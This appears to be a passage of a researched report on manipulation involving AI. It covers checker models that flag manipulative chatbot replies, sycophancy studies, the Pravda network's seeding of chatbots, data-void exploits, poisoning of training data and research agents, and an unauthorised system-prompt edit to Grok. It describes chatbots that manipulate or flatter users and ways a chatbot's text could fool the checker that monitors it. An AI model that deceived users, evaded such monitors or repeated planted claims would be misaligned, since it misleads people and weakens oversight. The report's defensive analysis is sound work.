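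The opposite danger is that people rely on the checker too much. AI Watchdog missed about one in eight manipulative replies, and a user might assume that a reply was safe because it wasn't flagged. The DISARM researchers warn of a "protective honeypot", an interface that reassures people that it is safe to keep talking to a manipulative chatbot. They suggest that a checker should sometimes advise users to leave the conversation. Neither study followed people for weeks or later removed the checker, so it is unknown how dependent they would become.

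### Repairing deceptive web pages

A checker can also change what the user sees, instead of showing an alert that the user might ignore. *What You See Is Not What AI Gets* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) presents DPAgent, a June 2026 system that sits between the user and the web. It looks for designs that trick people into giving away personal data, such as pre-ticked consent boxes and disguised advertisements.

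DPAgent first tries to screen out pages altered to mislead AI systems. Such pages also affect chatbots that search the web. An AI agent then explores the site as a user would, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro examines screenshots for deceptive elements. Finally, another agent repairs the page, for instance by adding a warning, blocking an advertisement or setting cookie choices to the user's preference.

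On test pages with 282 deceptive elements, DPAgent detected 243 and repaired 218, or 77% of the total. Its F1 score for detection, which combines the share of elements found with the share of detections that are correct, was 0.82 out of 1. Forty people rated the repairs 4.1 out of 5 for effectiveness.

False alarms are a problem here too. The reported figures imply that DPAgent wrongly flagged 43 of 233 harmless pages, or 18%. It found deceptive patterns on 98% of the 485 popular websites it examined, but it visited about 11 pages per site. If its errors were independent, a site with 11 harmless pages would have an 89% chance of at least one false flag, so the 98% figure is weak evidence of how common such patterns are.

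The screening step blocked 91% of pages that an AI had regenerated from scratch. It was less effective against small, targeted changes to real pages. With every defence switched on, DPAgent recognised the deceptive element in 41–66% of those cases, depending on the kind of change, compared with 21–53% without the defences.

### Whether the checker can be talked round

A checker has to read what the manipulative chatbot writes, so the text could mislead it too. Huang, Kwak and An (2026), in *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?*, tested six models by arguing for false answers over several rounds. Llama 3.3 70B, the model behind AI Watchdog, resisted the arguments on 45% of general-knowledge questions, 13% of medical questions and 7% of judgements about hate speech. GPT-4o-mini resisted more often, on 84%, 43% and 88%. AI Watchdog's classifier has an easier task, because it labels one exchange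 at a time and nobody argues with it. Still, a chatbot could write its replies to mislead the checker as well as the user.

Training models on their own failures raised GPT-4o-mini's resistance to 98.6% and that of a small model, Mistral 7B, from 36% to 79%, but the Llama models stayed below 14%. These scores measure only resistance, so a model that never changed its position would score 100%.

A checker that never withdrew an alert would be a nuisance. If it flags a one-sided summary and the user explains that they asked for one to prepare for a debate, it should withdraw the alert. It should keep the alert if the chatbot merely insists that a biased summary is balanced.

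Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024), in *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*, trained models to defend right answers and give up wrong ones. To create the training examples, they had two small models debate trivia questions and scored each possible reply by how many correct answers it led to. This training cut the rate at which Llama 3.1 70B adopted misinformation from 61% to 23%. Training only to resist persuasion cut it further, to 15%, but those models did badly on a test that mixed good and bad arguments. After balanced training, the model mostly chose whichever answer seemed more plausible to it, so it could still choose a plausible falsehood.

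Most work on sycophancy has measured only whether models give in to pressure from users. In *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) trained four small open models to keep a correct answer when a user pushed back without giving a reason, then measured both whether the models gave in and whether they would still correct a wrong answer when shown real evidence. In the worst case, on fact-checking questions, Llama 3.1 8B gave in 33 percentage points less often, but it also corrected its mistakes about 50 points less often.

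The training made models give in less in 12 of the 16 combinations of model and question set, but in nine of those 12 it also made them worse at using evidence. When Ma and colleagues trained for both goals together, the loss in the worst case disappeared, but the two abilities still didn't improve together in seven of the 16 combinations.

Larger models show a similar pattern. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) found that Claude Opus 5 adopted an answer suggested by the user 21% of the time, compared with 78% for Claude Sonnet 5. But Opus was also much less willing to accept suggestions from a source that the prompt described as trustworthy, such as a textbook. It adopted these 27% of the time, compared with 98% for Sonnet, although half of them were correct. Instructions not to defer to the user also made the models less willing to accept trustworthy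 sources. In two small models, switching off 1,000 of the billions of weights, chosen for their role in sycophancy, made the models less likely to adopt suggestions from either users or trustworthy sources.

Neither sycophancy study tested a model monitoring another AI, but both suggest that training a checker to be stubborn would be a poor way to protect it. Shapira and colleagues also found that false claims swayed models far more when they seemed to come from a credible source than when they were only the user's opinion. An invented citation may therefore be more likely to fool a checker than repeated insistence. A checker that looked up the citation would be safer than one that only judged the text, provided the source itself was sound.

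### Who runs the checker

The company behind a chatbot is in the best position to check it, because the company knows the chatbot's instructions and may be able to see its plans. DISARM's tags depended on that kind of access. But the company may also profit from the behaviour a checker would flag. An outside organisation avoids this conflict of interest but has to work from the text alone, and DISARM's classifier failed under that condition. One compromise would be to give an independent checker access to the instructions, as with the audits proposed for notices about a chatbot's aims.

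A checker that uses another company's model can still make the same mistakes as the chatbot it checks. AI Watchdog used a model from Meta to check one from OpenAI, which makes identical faults less likely, but large models learn from much of the same web text. Suppose a chatbot makes 100 misleading claims and the checker normally misses 13% of such claims. If 50 of them repeat a falsehood that both models have learned, the checker will probably miss all 50, along with six or seven of the others.

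Privacy complicates the choice further, because a checker has to read the whole conversation. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite a survey in which 82% of people rated their conversations with chatbots as sensitive or highly sensitive. They want the checker to run on the user's device, although their prototype ran on a server. Most phones and laptops could run only a much smaller model than Llama 3.3 70B. The smallest model that Huang and colleagues tested, with 3 billion parameters, resisted false arguments less than 5% of the time. One model with 7 billion parameters resisted better than Llama 3.3 70B, so size isn't decisive, but a checker small enough to run on the user's device could still be easy to fool.

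Whoever runs the checker also gains influence over its users. AI Watchdog's alerts changed people's choices without increasing their reported awareness of manipulation. An operator paid by Hotel B could have the checker issue an alert whenever a chatbot recommended Hotel A, and users might never realise that the checker was steering them. Poonsiriwong and colleagues therefore want independent audits of the checker as well as of the chatbot.

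## Chatbots and research agents that read manipulated pages

A chatbot, like a checker that looks up its citations, is only as reliable as the pages it finds. When someone asks about a recent event or a product, most chatbots now search the web and combine some of the results into one answer. A propagandist who gets a page into those results can reach people who would never have opened it, through an assistant they already trust. In two audits from 2025, chatbots repeated false Russian claims in 33% and 5% of answers. The rates differed largely because the auditors asked different questions. For AI agents that write long reports, excluding doubtful kinds of source has worked better than checking the text for anything odd.

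### The Pravda network

Pravda is a network of websites that look like news sites and spread pro-Kremlin claims. According to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds*, it started in April 2022 and by early 2025 had about 150 sites covering 49 countries. It republishes material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers in dozens of languages, and produces no original articles.

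In March 2025, NewsGuard, a company that sells reliability ratings of news sites, reported that ten leading chatbots had repeated false claims from a Moscow-based network in 33% of their answers. Sadeghi and Blachez (2025), in *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools*, argued that the network, which published 3.6 million articles in 2024, was targeting AI models rather than human readers, a tactic researchers call LLM grooming. They cited John Mark Dougan, an American propagandist in Moscow, who had told Russian officials that spreading Russian narratives could "change worldwide AI".

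Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, got a very different result a few weeks later. They asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok 13 questions, each four times from Britain and four times from Switzerland. Of the 416 answers, 21 (5%) confirmed a false claim and 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site. Only four answers used a Pravda site to support a false claim.

### How two audits got 33% and 5%

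NewsGuard's audits usually test a chatbot on each false claim with three prompts. An innocent prompt asks whether the claim is true, a leading prompt assumes that it is, and a malign prompt is meant to elicit misinformation. For example, Kremlin-aligned outlets blamed Ukraine after Russia shelled a historic Ukrainian monastery in June 2026. An innocent prompt would ask whether Ukraine had bombed the monastery, a leading prompt would ask why Ukraine had bombed it, and a malign prompt would request a news article blaming Ukraine for the attack.

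Alyukov and colleagues asked only yes-or-no questions, such as "Did Zelensky ban Truth Social?", which are close to NewsGuard's innocent prompts. Suppose a chatbot repeats false claims in 5% of answers to innocent prompts, 30% of answers to leading ones and 65% of answers to malign ones. An audit using equal numbers of all three would report 33%, compared with 5% for an audit using only innocent prompts.

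Those figures are invented, and real chatbots don't always get worse in that order. Claude gave false information in 4 of 20 answers to innocent and leading prompts, and in none of 10 answers to malign ones, when NewsGuard tested it on pro-Iranian claims in April 2026.

The two audits also sorted the answers differently. Alyukov and colleagues used two categories, so an answer that neither confirmed nor denied a claim counted as not supporting it. NewsGuard counted inconclusive answers separately. In the March audit, 33.5% of answers repeated the false claim, 48.2% debunked it and 18.2% were inconclusive, according to The Decoder's *Russian fake news network floods western AI chatbots*.

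Alyukov and colleagues accuse NewsGuard of confusing answers that repeated a claim with answers that flagged it as disinformation. This probably doesn't explain the gap, because The Decoder's breakdown lists debunking answers separately, even when they linked to misleading sites. Their complaint about transparency is stronger, because NewsGuard published neither its full set of prompts nor its coding rules, so nobody outside the company can repeat the audit.

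The 5% figure should also be treated with caution, because it comes from 13 questions on a single day and the chatbots behaved very differently. Gemini gave 14 of the 21 false answers but never cited a Pravda site, while Copilot accounted for 28 of the 34 citations. Most of the false answers therefore had no visible connection to the network. Gemini may have learned the claims in training, read them on pages it didn't cite, or guessed.

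Answers could make the Pravda network look respectable even when they didn't support a false claim. Of the 30 answers that cited a Pravda site without endorsing its claim, only one identified the site as a source of disinformation. About a third presented the site's claims among "conflicting reports".

### Deliberate seeding and data voids

Alyukov and colleagues think that data voids explain most of the citations. A data void is a topic on which reliable sources have published little, so poor sources dominate the search results. Their three questions about widely debunked claims, such as whether NATO forces are fighting in Ukraine, produced no Pravda citations in 96 answers. Five narrow questions, modelled on stories that only Pravda sites had published, produced 20 citations in 160 answers. The five questions taken from NewsGuard produced 14 in 160.

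They also argue that a network trying to exploit voids would concentrate on obscure topics, whereas Pravda republishes pro-Kremlin material on almost everything. This second argument is weaker, because a network that publishes millions of articles doesn't have to choose its topics. Some of those articles will land in a void anyway. The audit shows where Pravda's pages reach chatbot users, but it gives little evidence of why its operators publish them. It does suggest that volume achieves little on topics that reliable outlets have covered well.

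Other researchers have since shown that people can exploit a void deliberately. Guerra, Jobe and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs*, set up 56 topics on which reliable content was scarce or absent and published one page of invented claims about each. They then asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity's Sonar Pro about the topics in neutral, excited and sceptical tones. The planted pages appeared in 31% of the 504 answers, nearly always as cited sources.

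Search engines provided most of the protection. Pages on an established website appeared in 56% of answers, while pages on new sites that search engines had to discover by themselves never appeared. Planted pages succeeded most when tied to breaking news, perhaps because search engines favour recent pages and reliable reports take time. They succeeded least with loaded questions of the kind conspiracy theorists ask. Guerra and colleagues suggest that such questions may trigger the models' safeguards.

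Users could do little to protect themselves. The planted page appeared in 28% of answers to sceptical questions and 31% of answers to neutral ones, a difference that could easily be chance. Sceptical wording did make a warning more likely. Among answers that used the planted claims, 41% expressed some doubt when the question was sceptical, compared with 16% when it was neutral and 27% overall. About 22% of all answers therefore passed the claims on without a warning.

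When the question included phrases from the planted page, the page appeared in 39% of answers instead of 31%. It is therefore safer for someone who has just read an alarming post to ask about it in their own words. The experiment can't show how often a planted page would appear in answers on a subject such as vaccine safety, where it would compete with thousands of reliable pages.

### What the 2026 audits found

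NewsGuard also regularly tests chatbots on false claims in the news, whatever their origin. In August 2025, chatbots repeated these claims in 35% of responses, up from 18% a year earlier, according to beSpacific's *Chatbots Spread Falsehoods 35% of the Time*. Over the same period, the share of questions they declined to answer fell from 31% to zero, as chatbots began to search the web. In 2024, they had therefore repeated false claims in about 26% of the questions they did answer, so roughly half of the increase came from answering questions they would previously have declined. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) reports a rate of a little over 28% across 11 chatbots in January 2026.

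By then the Pravda network had grown to nearly 300 active sites, which had published 6.3 million articles in 2025. Marchl, Chomnalez and Blachez (2026), in *Claude’s Foreign-Influence Problem*, found that Claude, previously the best performer in NewsGuard's audits, repeated pro-Kremlin claims in 15% of answers to innocent and leading prompts and cited Russian state-affiliated media each time. In earlier audits it had cited such media in 4% of answers to similar prompts. The evidence that Claude had got worse is weak, because the 15% represents three answers out of 20, which is consistent with a true rate from about 3% to 38%.

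In one of the errors, Claude said that the French magazine Le Point had reported that 20,000 wounded Ukrainian soldiers were staying in France illegally. The claim came from a fake video with the magazine's logo, and Claude cited a Pravda site that had repeated it. A search of Le Point's website would have found no such report. Two and a half months later, Meta AI made the same mistake.

That second error comes from a test that the American broadcaster NPR ran with NewsGuard in July 2026. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes putting 30 questions to six popular chatbots, with one neutral and one leading question for each of 15 false narratives from Russia, China and Iran. The chatbots debunked the narratives about three-quarters of the time. To pass, an answer had to challenge the claim at the start, analyse it accurately at some point and reach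 the right conclusion. Meta AI wrote in the sixth paragraph of its answer that it couldn't find official confirmation of the Le Point story, but the answer still failed.

NPR also put the questions to four search engines, which other audits had mostly not done. It counted a search as a failure if every relevant link on the first page repeated the false claim uncritically. Chatbots left false claims completely unchallenged less often than the search results did. The AI summaries above the search results did worse than both, and Microsoft Bing's failed to debunk the claims most of the time. Someone who distrusts chatbots and uses a search engine instead may therefore be no better protected, especially if they read only the summary at the top.

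| Audit | Chatbots | Subject | Answers that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sadeghi and Blachez, March 2025 | 10 | Claims spread by Pravda | 33% |
| Alyukov and colleagues, April 2025 | 4 | Claims spread by Pravda | 5% |
| NewsGuard, January 2026 | 11 | False claims in the news | Over 28% |
| Marchl and colleagues, April 2026 | Claude only | Pro-Kremlin claims, typical users' prompts | 15% (3 of 20) |
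| NPR, July 2026 | 6 | Russian, Chinese and Iranian claims | About 25%, including muddled answers |

These percentages don't measure how often ordinary users encounter propaganda, because the auditors asked only about stories they already knew were false. Google made this objection to NPR's test, calling the questions rare and unrepresentative.

The rates may also be higher in other languages. When asked in English about a petition against Taiwan's president, ChatGPT said the reported numbers seemed to come from Chinese state media and affiliated accounts. In a separate NewsGuard audit, the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek was asked a similar question in Mandarin and cited the Russian outlet Sputnik for the false claim that over a third of Taiwan's population had signed.

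NewsGuard has a commercial interest in these results because it sells source ratings that AI companies might buy to fix the problem. In May 2026 it announced that its ratings now appear in ChatGPT and Gemini responses, according to Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026). This is a good reason to want its prompts published, but the findings still deserve attention. NPR judged the answers itself and got a failure rate close to NewsGuard's January figure, although it relied on NewsGuard's choice of claims and its fact-checks.

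### Propaganda in training data

Chatbots can also absorb propaganda in training, before they search for anything. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how much text planted in public comment sections would end up in a training dataset. They worked with stored copies of web pages and posted nothing online. About 3.4% of the pages had comments, the software that extracts text kept 71.9% of the planted ones, and 5.5% of those survived the filters that remove low-quality pages:

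0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%.

Graf and colleagues point out that this is about twice Wikipedia's share of the documents in one modern dataset (0.067%). The comparison overstates an attacker's likely reach, because the attacker would have to post on every crawled page that has comments. Still, the filters clearly don't remove everything.

To test whether the surviving text affects models, they trained small ones on data with planted arguments for one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. The models came to favour the planted choice. Further training to follow instructions, which every commercial chatbot goes through, removed much of the effect. The smallest model kept about 40% of it and the larger ones less than 15%. The largest had only 1.3 billion parameters, so the experiment is weak evidence about commercial chatbots, but it is reassuring that the larger models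 kept less of the effect.

Developers can filter more heavily where they expect problems. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) did this for Russian-language web text, partly because of the Pravda network. Another reason was that Russian law suppresses dissenting opinions on subjects such as LGBT rights, so even ordinary Russian web pages lean towards the state's view. Blocking a list of propaganda sites wouldn't address that bias.

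Deciding how much to remove is difficult. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) identified 118 million state-media articles in a web collection that developers use to train models. Many of them are probably routine reports on weather, sport or local government, and deleting them all could leave a model with much less information about some countries. Adding good material may be safer. NPR cites research by Morgan Wack of the University of Zurich and others in which models handled false narratives much better after fact-checking articles had entered their training data.

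### One altered page, many reports

Deep-research agents run many web searches on a question and write a report with citations. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026), in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, found that running many searches often doesn't limit the influence of a bad page, because searches on the same topic keep returning the same few pages. Anyone can add to many of these pages, such as Reddit threads and Wikipedia articles.

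The Cornell Tech team gave 176 questions on 11 topics to three open-source agents called STORM, Co-STORM and OmniThink. The topics included restaurants, antivirus software and cancelling a subscription. User-written pages made up 17–23% of what the agents retrieved. The researchers then simulated an attack in which someone edits one frequently used page per topic to add a sentence recommending an invented product or business. They inserted the sentence into the agents' search results without changing the live web.

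The altered page came up in 57–76% of runs, depending on the agent, and 22–37% of all reports mentioned the invented name. The paper's abstract gives 38–51%, which counts only runs in which the altered page came up. In another test, with 460 questions about medical supplements, 10% of reports mentioned a compound that doesn't exist. Moderators of supplement forums on Reddit told the researchers that people are already trying this.

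The agents were much more likely to recommend an invented roadside-assistance service than an invented cryptocurrency. All three ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, and newer models may be harder to mislead. Zhang and colleagues couldn't test the attack on commercial agents without publishing false information, but they examined which sources those agents cited. Google's Gemini Deep Research took 12.1% of its citations from user-written sites and OpenAI's agent took only 0.4%, so the risk probably varies a great deal between products.

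### Leaving out what users write

The simplest defence is to drop user-written sites from the search results. Zhang and colleagues blocked eight such sites, including Reddit, Wikipedia and YouTube, for Co-STORM, the agent that had been easiest to fool. This stops attackers who can write only on those sites from getting their text to the agent.

| | All sources | User-written sites blocked |
|---|---|---|
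| Web pages retrieved per question | 12.5 | 10.2 |
| Citations in the report | 14.9 | 12.9 |
| Quality score (1 to 5) | 4.30 | 4.26 |
| Diversity of sources (0 to 1) | 0.604 | 0.585 |

The measured loss of quality is small, but the measurements probably miss most of it. An AI model scored the reports for coverage, novelty, relevance and depth, and Zhang and colleagues note that such scores mainly reflect how well the agent writes. For a question such as how to cancel a broadband contract, other customers may be the best source and the company's own website one of the worst. Yet a well-written report could score 4.3 without mentioning the trick that a hundred customers describe on Reddit.

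Co-STORM also made no extra searches to replace the pages it had lost. An agent that did might replace some of the 2.3 missing sources, though not the kind of knowledge they contained. A fixed list of eight sites leaves out smaller forums, product reviews, comment sections and hacked official sites.

A less drastic option is to block user-written pages only where a mistake could do serious harm. If someone asks about an unapproved supplement, the agent can ignore forum posts with little loss to the user. User-written pages are much more useful for finding a place to have brunch, and the worst outcome of trusting a false one is a wasted trip to a restaurant that doesn't exist.

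### Screening the text

Blocking removes honest posts along with planted ones, so a filter that could tell them apart would be much better. Earlier attacks on AI search often relied on near-gibberish strings that a computer had optimised to attract the model. Such text has high perplexity, meaning that each next word is hard for a language model to predict, so a filter can remove it.

Zhang and colleagues tried three fluency measures of this kind on 300 altered snippets from search results and 300 ordinary ones of similar length. The altered snippets were more predictable. An AI had written the planted sentences in smooth, standard prose, whereas people on forums make typing errors, use slang and leave sentences unfinished. A filter that removes clumsy text would therefore discard real users' posts and keep the planted advertisement.

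Researchers often summarise a filter's performance with the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the chance that the filter ranks a randomly chosen altered snippet as more suspicious than a randomly chosen ordinary one. A perfect filter scores 1, and random guessing scores 0.5. The best of the three measures scored 0.675, but only when it treated more fluent text as more suspicious. With the usual assumption that less fluent text is more suspicious, it would have scored 0.325.

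Reversing the filter doesn't make it useful. If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, a filter with an AUROC of 0.675 that caught half of the altered snippets would also discard about 26% of the ordinary ones. If one snippet in 100 were altered, only about 2% of the discarded snippets would be altered ones. The honest users who write most clearly would lose the most. Any detector that judges by style has the same weakness.

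An AI model could instead read each snippet and judge whether it looks like covert advertising. Zhang and colleagues calculated how many extra model calls this would require but didn't test how well it works. Screening only user-written pages would increase the agent's model calls by 7–11%, and screening every page would increase them by 33–61%. The smaller increase seems acceptable, but accuracy is a bigger concern because a happy customer and a paid promoter can write the same sentence.

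### Comparing finished reports

The last defence they tried was to check the finished report for damage. They compared each successfully manipulated report with a clean one on the same question, using two measures of text similarity. On one measure, these pairs scored between 0.86 and 0.89, depending on the agent, while pairs of clean reports on different questions about the same topic scored only 0.72 to 0.80. A manipulated report therefore doesn't stand out, because the attack changes only a sentence or two.

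This baseline makes the defence look worse than it might be. Two reports on different questions should differ more than two on the same question, with or without an attack. Comparing two clean reports on the same question would have been fairer, because it would show how much an agent's answers vary by chance. The conclusion would probably still hold, since a single invented restaurant hardly affects the overall similarity of two 500-word texts.

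The experiment doesn't rule out a more specific comparison, in which an agent writes its recommendations once with user-written pages and once without, then lists the names that appear only in the first version. Sol Azteca, a Mexican restaurant that the researchers invented, would be on that list. So would a real restaurant that only locals know about, so the agent shouldn't delete such names automatically. It could instead tell readers that the recommendation rests on a single Reddit comment. Readers could then decide how much to trust it, much as they discount a chatbot's arguments once they know its instructions. Nobody seems to have tested this method, which would roughly double the cost of a report.

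### What source ratings can add

Ratings are most useful against a network that someone has already identified. Once a search tool has a list of Pravda's sites, it can exclude them or tell readers who runs them. Chatbots rarely give this information. NewsGuard audited 168 answers about American elections and found that 48.2% cited at least one partisan site posing as a local news outlet, according to Novaknown's summary. Only one answer identified such a site as partisan, though a label with the owner's name would have been enough to do so.

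Ratings work much less well against content that has spread beyond its original sites. In *SWARM*, Tonneau, Dubey and colleagues (2026) asked trained coders to read 2,183 search results in nine languages, collected in January 2024, and judge whether each supported a pro-Kremlin narrative. A combined list of known propaganda sites caught only 35% of the 388 that did, and only 43% of the pages it flagged supported the narrative in question. Of the supportive pages it missed, 69% were on the sites of mainstream news outlets, governments, international organisations or fact-checkers.

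Some of those misses are acceptable. One was a commentary in the German newspaper *taz* arguing that sanctions hurt Europe more than Russia. The Kremlin says the same, but readers can inspect the argument and reject it, and a chatbot that hid it would be withholding an ordinary political opinion. Models that read the text did better than the list. GPT-5.4 found 69% of the supportive pages, and 73% of the pages it flagged were in fact supportive. The models' most common mistake was to treat pages that discussed a narrative as endorsing it, which could lead a filter to remove fact-checks along with the propaganda.

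A site rating is also little help with Reddit or Wikipedia, where quality varies between pages and even between sentences. Users can repeat propaganda there, where it no longer carries the original site's rating. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) found that Wikipedia contributors had steadily used Pravda sites as sources. A chatbot that blocks those sites but reads Wikipedia could still pick up their claims.

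### Filling data voids

If chatbots rely on poor sources mainly where good ones are missing, publishing good ones should help. Alyukov and colleagues recommend that search companies work with news organisations to cover topics that lack good sources in advance. One accurate article can inform every chatbot that searches the web, including those whose developers have done nothing about the problem. According to NPR, Wack found that AI tools gave inaccurate answers more often where questionable sources were plentiful and reliable ones were scarce, which supports this approach.

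But propagandists can create voids faster than journalists can fill them. Anyone can invent a supplement, scandal or slogan that no reliable source has written about. Fact-checkers also have to decide whether to draw attention to a rumour that few people have heard. Marc Faddoul of AI Forensics, a group in Paris that audits algorithms, told Marchl and colleagues that even articles exposing the Pravda network could push its sites up the search rankings. Publishers can reduce this risk by naming the sites without linking to them.

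A chatbot can at least detect a data void. Alyukov and colleagues suggest that search engines should pass their warnings about sparse results to the chatbots that use them. The chatbot could then tell the user that it found only one source, or several that all copy the same one. It would have to count independent sources rather than web pages. When the Pravda network spread an invented figure for Ukrainians drowning at the Hungarian border, 11 of its sites carried the claim, and a chatbot that counted pages would have treated them as 11 confirmations. The warning should come at the start of the answer, since few readers will reach a caveat several paragraphs down.

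### Moderating the pages themselves

Moderators can remove a planted sentence before any agent reads it, which also protects human visitors. After a draft of the Cornell Tech study became public, some Reddit communities changed their rules to deal with attempts to influence AI answers. Zhang and colleagues didn't measure how long planted text survives on a real page, so their results apply only to text that moderators have missed.

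Even on Wikipedia, which is closely watched, one editor of the Chinese edition invented hundreds of articles on Russian history, and the hoax lasted more than ten years before anyone exposed it in 2022. A plausible restaurant tip in an old Reddit thread gives moderators far fewer clues that something is wrong, and AI agents may be the thread's only remaining readers.

Developers could make the moderators' job easier. For example, an agent could ignore comments and edits from the past few days to give people time to remove bad ones. The delay would matter little for a question about antivirus software but would make the agent useless for breaking news. Developers could also report suspicious passages to the sites that host them. Unpaid volunteers currently do much of the work of keeping these pages trustworthy, which benefits the companies whose products depend on them.

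## When a trusted account, signature or assistant is taken over

Moderators and source ratings can limit the damage from a bad page, but sometimes a false message comes from a source that people use to check other claims. A compromised source keeps its reputation while someone else controls what it publishes or which instructions it follows. Checks on origin then mislead people even though the results are correct. The account does belong to the news agency, the camera did sign the picture, and the assistant is the one the user talked to yesterday. In three well-documented incidents, the problem was discovered quickly because the false content was conspicuous or because an outsider looked for a flaw. Experiments from 2026 suggest that a less conspicuous takeover of an assistant would barely change people's political views but could strongly affect what they choose to buy.

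### The Associated Press, April 2013

At 1:07 p.m. on 23 April 2013, hackers posted a false report from the Twitter account of the Associated Press (AP), an American news agency: "Breaking: Two Explosions in the White House and Barack Obama is injured". The Dow Jones index fell by about 1%, from 14,697 to 14,554, according to MPR News' *Hackers compromise AP Twitter account* (2013). Reuters estimated that the S&P 500 briefly lost $136.5 billion in value, according to KQED's *How a Phony Tweet Moved the Markets*.

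Prices recovered just as fast. The Associated Press (2013) reported that day that it had denied the tweet at 1:12 p.m. and that stocks, bonds and crude oil were back near their earlier prices by about 1:13. Twitter suspended the account only after 15 minutes and about 4,000 retweets, according to ABC News' *AP Twitter Hacked, Sends False Tweet of Explosions at White House* (2013). Prices had therefore recovered before Twitter suspended the account, so the correction mattered more than the suspension.

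The hijacking defeated the most common advice for judging a post, which is to check who published it. Readers who checked found the real account of a reliable agency with nearly two million followers. The hoax was exposed because AP had other ways to reach people. DW's *Hoax AP tweet causes panic* (2013) notes that the message never appeared on the agency's news wire, which other media rely on, and that AP published its denial through another account. An AP reporter also told journalists waiting for the White House briefing about the hoax, and the president's spokesman said there that he had just been with Obama. A trader with access to the wire could have noticed that such a major story was missing from it.

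The attackers had also targeted a second account, AP Mobile, so a reader who looked there for confirmation could have found another hijacked account. AP disabled its remaining Twitter accounts as a precaution and had the main one back by the next morning.

Less than an hour before the post, AP staff had received a well-disguised phishing email, a message designed to trick people into revealing their passwords. The Syrian Electronic Army, a group of hackers who supported Syria's president, claimed responsibility. In 2016, American prosecutors charged two Syrians with conspiracy over a long series of such attacks. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Computer Hacking Conspiracy Charges Unsealed Against Members of Syrian Electronic Army* describes the same false post, without naming the news organisation, and says the group hijacked accounts with stolen usernames and passwords.

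A month after the attack, Twitter offered users an optional second login check, a code sent by text message. A security specialist quoted in AFP's *Twitter tightens security after high-profile breaches* (2013) pointed out that many people in a newsroom often share one password, which makes a code sent to a single phone awkward to use. Newsroom accounts were therefore among the least likely to adopt the check, even though they most needed it.

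Many commentators blamed trading software that scans the news for alarming words and sells automatically. This is plausible given how fast prices fell, but *Social Media, Financial Algorithms and the Hack Crash* notes that trading firms keep their algorithms secret, which makes the cause hard to prove. Sales made in those minutes were presumably at a loss, and the quick recovery didn't reverse them.

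### Nikon's camera certificates, September 2025

A signature can mislead without anyone stealing the key. On 27 August 2025, Nikon released firmware that made the Z6III its first camera to support signed C2PA records, which show who signed a file and whether it has changed since. The company aimed the service mainly at news organisations and others who need people to trust their pictures. Eight days later, Nikon confirmed a serious flaw that photographer Adam Horshack had discovered.

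The flaw was in the multiple-exposure mode, which combines several shots into one picture. Horshack found that in this mode the camera would accept a file from another, uncertified camera and sign the result. The first demonstration used a photograph of a screenshot. The second, described in Nikon Rumors' *Nikon sent out a new notice*, used a picture of a pug flying an airliner, which Horshack had generated with Google's Gemini. Horshack converted the picture to Nikon's raw format and inserted it into a file from a second Z6III. The certified camera signed it, and an online verifier accepted the signature.

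The cryptography worked as designed, since the signature was genuine and the file matched it. But the assumption that the camera would sign only what its own sensor had recorded was wrong. For a picture editor, a misleading signature like this is worse than none, because a valid signature is a reason to stop checking the picture.

Nikon first suspended the service, which stopped new cameras from getting certificates. Cameras that already had one could keep signing as long as their owners didn't connect them to Nikon's cloud. About two weeks later, Nikon emailed registered users to say that it was invalidating every certificate it had issued. PetaPixel's *Nikon Can't Fully Solve the Z6 III's C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) explains that even this wasn't enough, because the available checking tools could look up whether a manufacturer had revoked a certificate but didn't do so by default. The forged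 picture failed when Horshack forced the check, but still passed with the default settings.

A revocation has no effect if nobody looks it up. Horshack asked the developers of one widely used tool to make the check automatic. The documentation of the open-source C2PA library, published by the Content Authenticity Initiative, lists a configuration in which the online look-up is switched off, possibly because a look-up takes time and needs an internet connection.

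Revocation also hurt honest users, such as photojournalists who had used the service properly. Nikon told users that the records attached to their existing pictures could no longer serve as proof of where the pictures came from. The flaw had been present from the first day, so even the earliest signatures weren't safe. The service was still disabled nearly a year later, according to Nikon Rumors' *Nikon Image Space is no more, Nikon Imaging Cloud will be enhanced* (2026).

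### Grok's instructions, May 2025

On 14 May 2025, Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, began telling users of the social network X about a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa. According to xAI's statement, which VentureBeat reproduced, someone had made an unauthorised change to Grok's instructions at about 3:15 that morning, Pacific time. The change required Grok to give a particular answer on a political topic.

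Whoever made the change got around the company's process for reviewing edits to the instructions. People who had learned to trust Grok's answers saw no new name or unfamiliar website that might have made them suspicious. They noticed anyway because Grok brought up South Africa in reply to unrelated questions, as heise online's *Manipulation of the system prompt* reported. This went on for several hours. If the change had affected only answers to questions about South Africa, it would probably have lasted much longer.

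xAI reversed the change and promised to publish Grok's instructions on GitHub, a site where developers share code and anyone can see what has changed between versions. It also promised extra checks to stop employees from editing the instructions without a review, and a team to monitor answers around the clock. Publishing the instructions is the most useful of these measures, because it's the only one that outsiders can use themselves.

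The explanation is weak because almost everything the public knows about the cause comes from xAI, which didn't name the person responsible. Users can't tell an unauthorised change from an authorised one that the company regrets. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* notes that xAI had also blamed an unauthorised change in February 2025, when Grok briefly censored certain sources. The trouble continued after publication, and xAI later had to reverse other changes to the instructions after Grok gave racist answers, as The Decoder (2025) reported.

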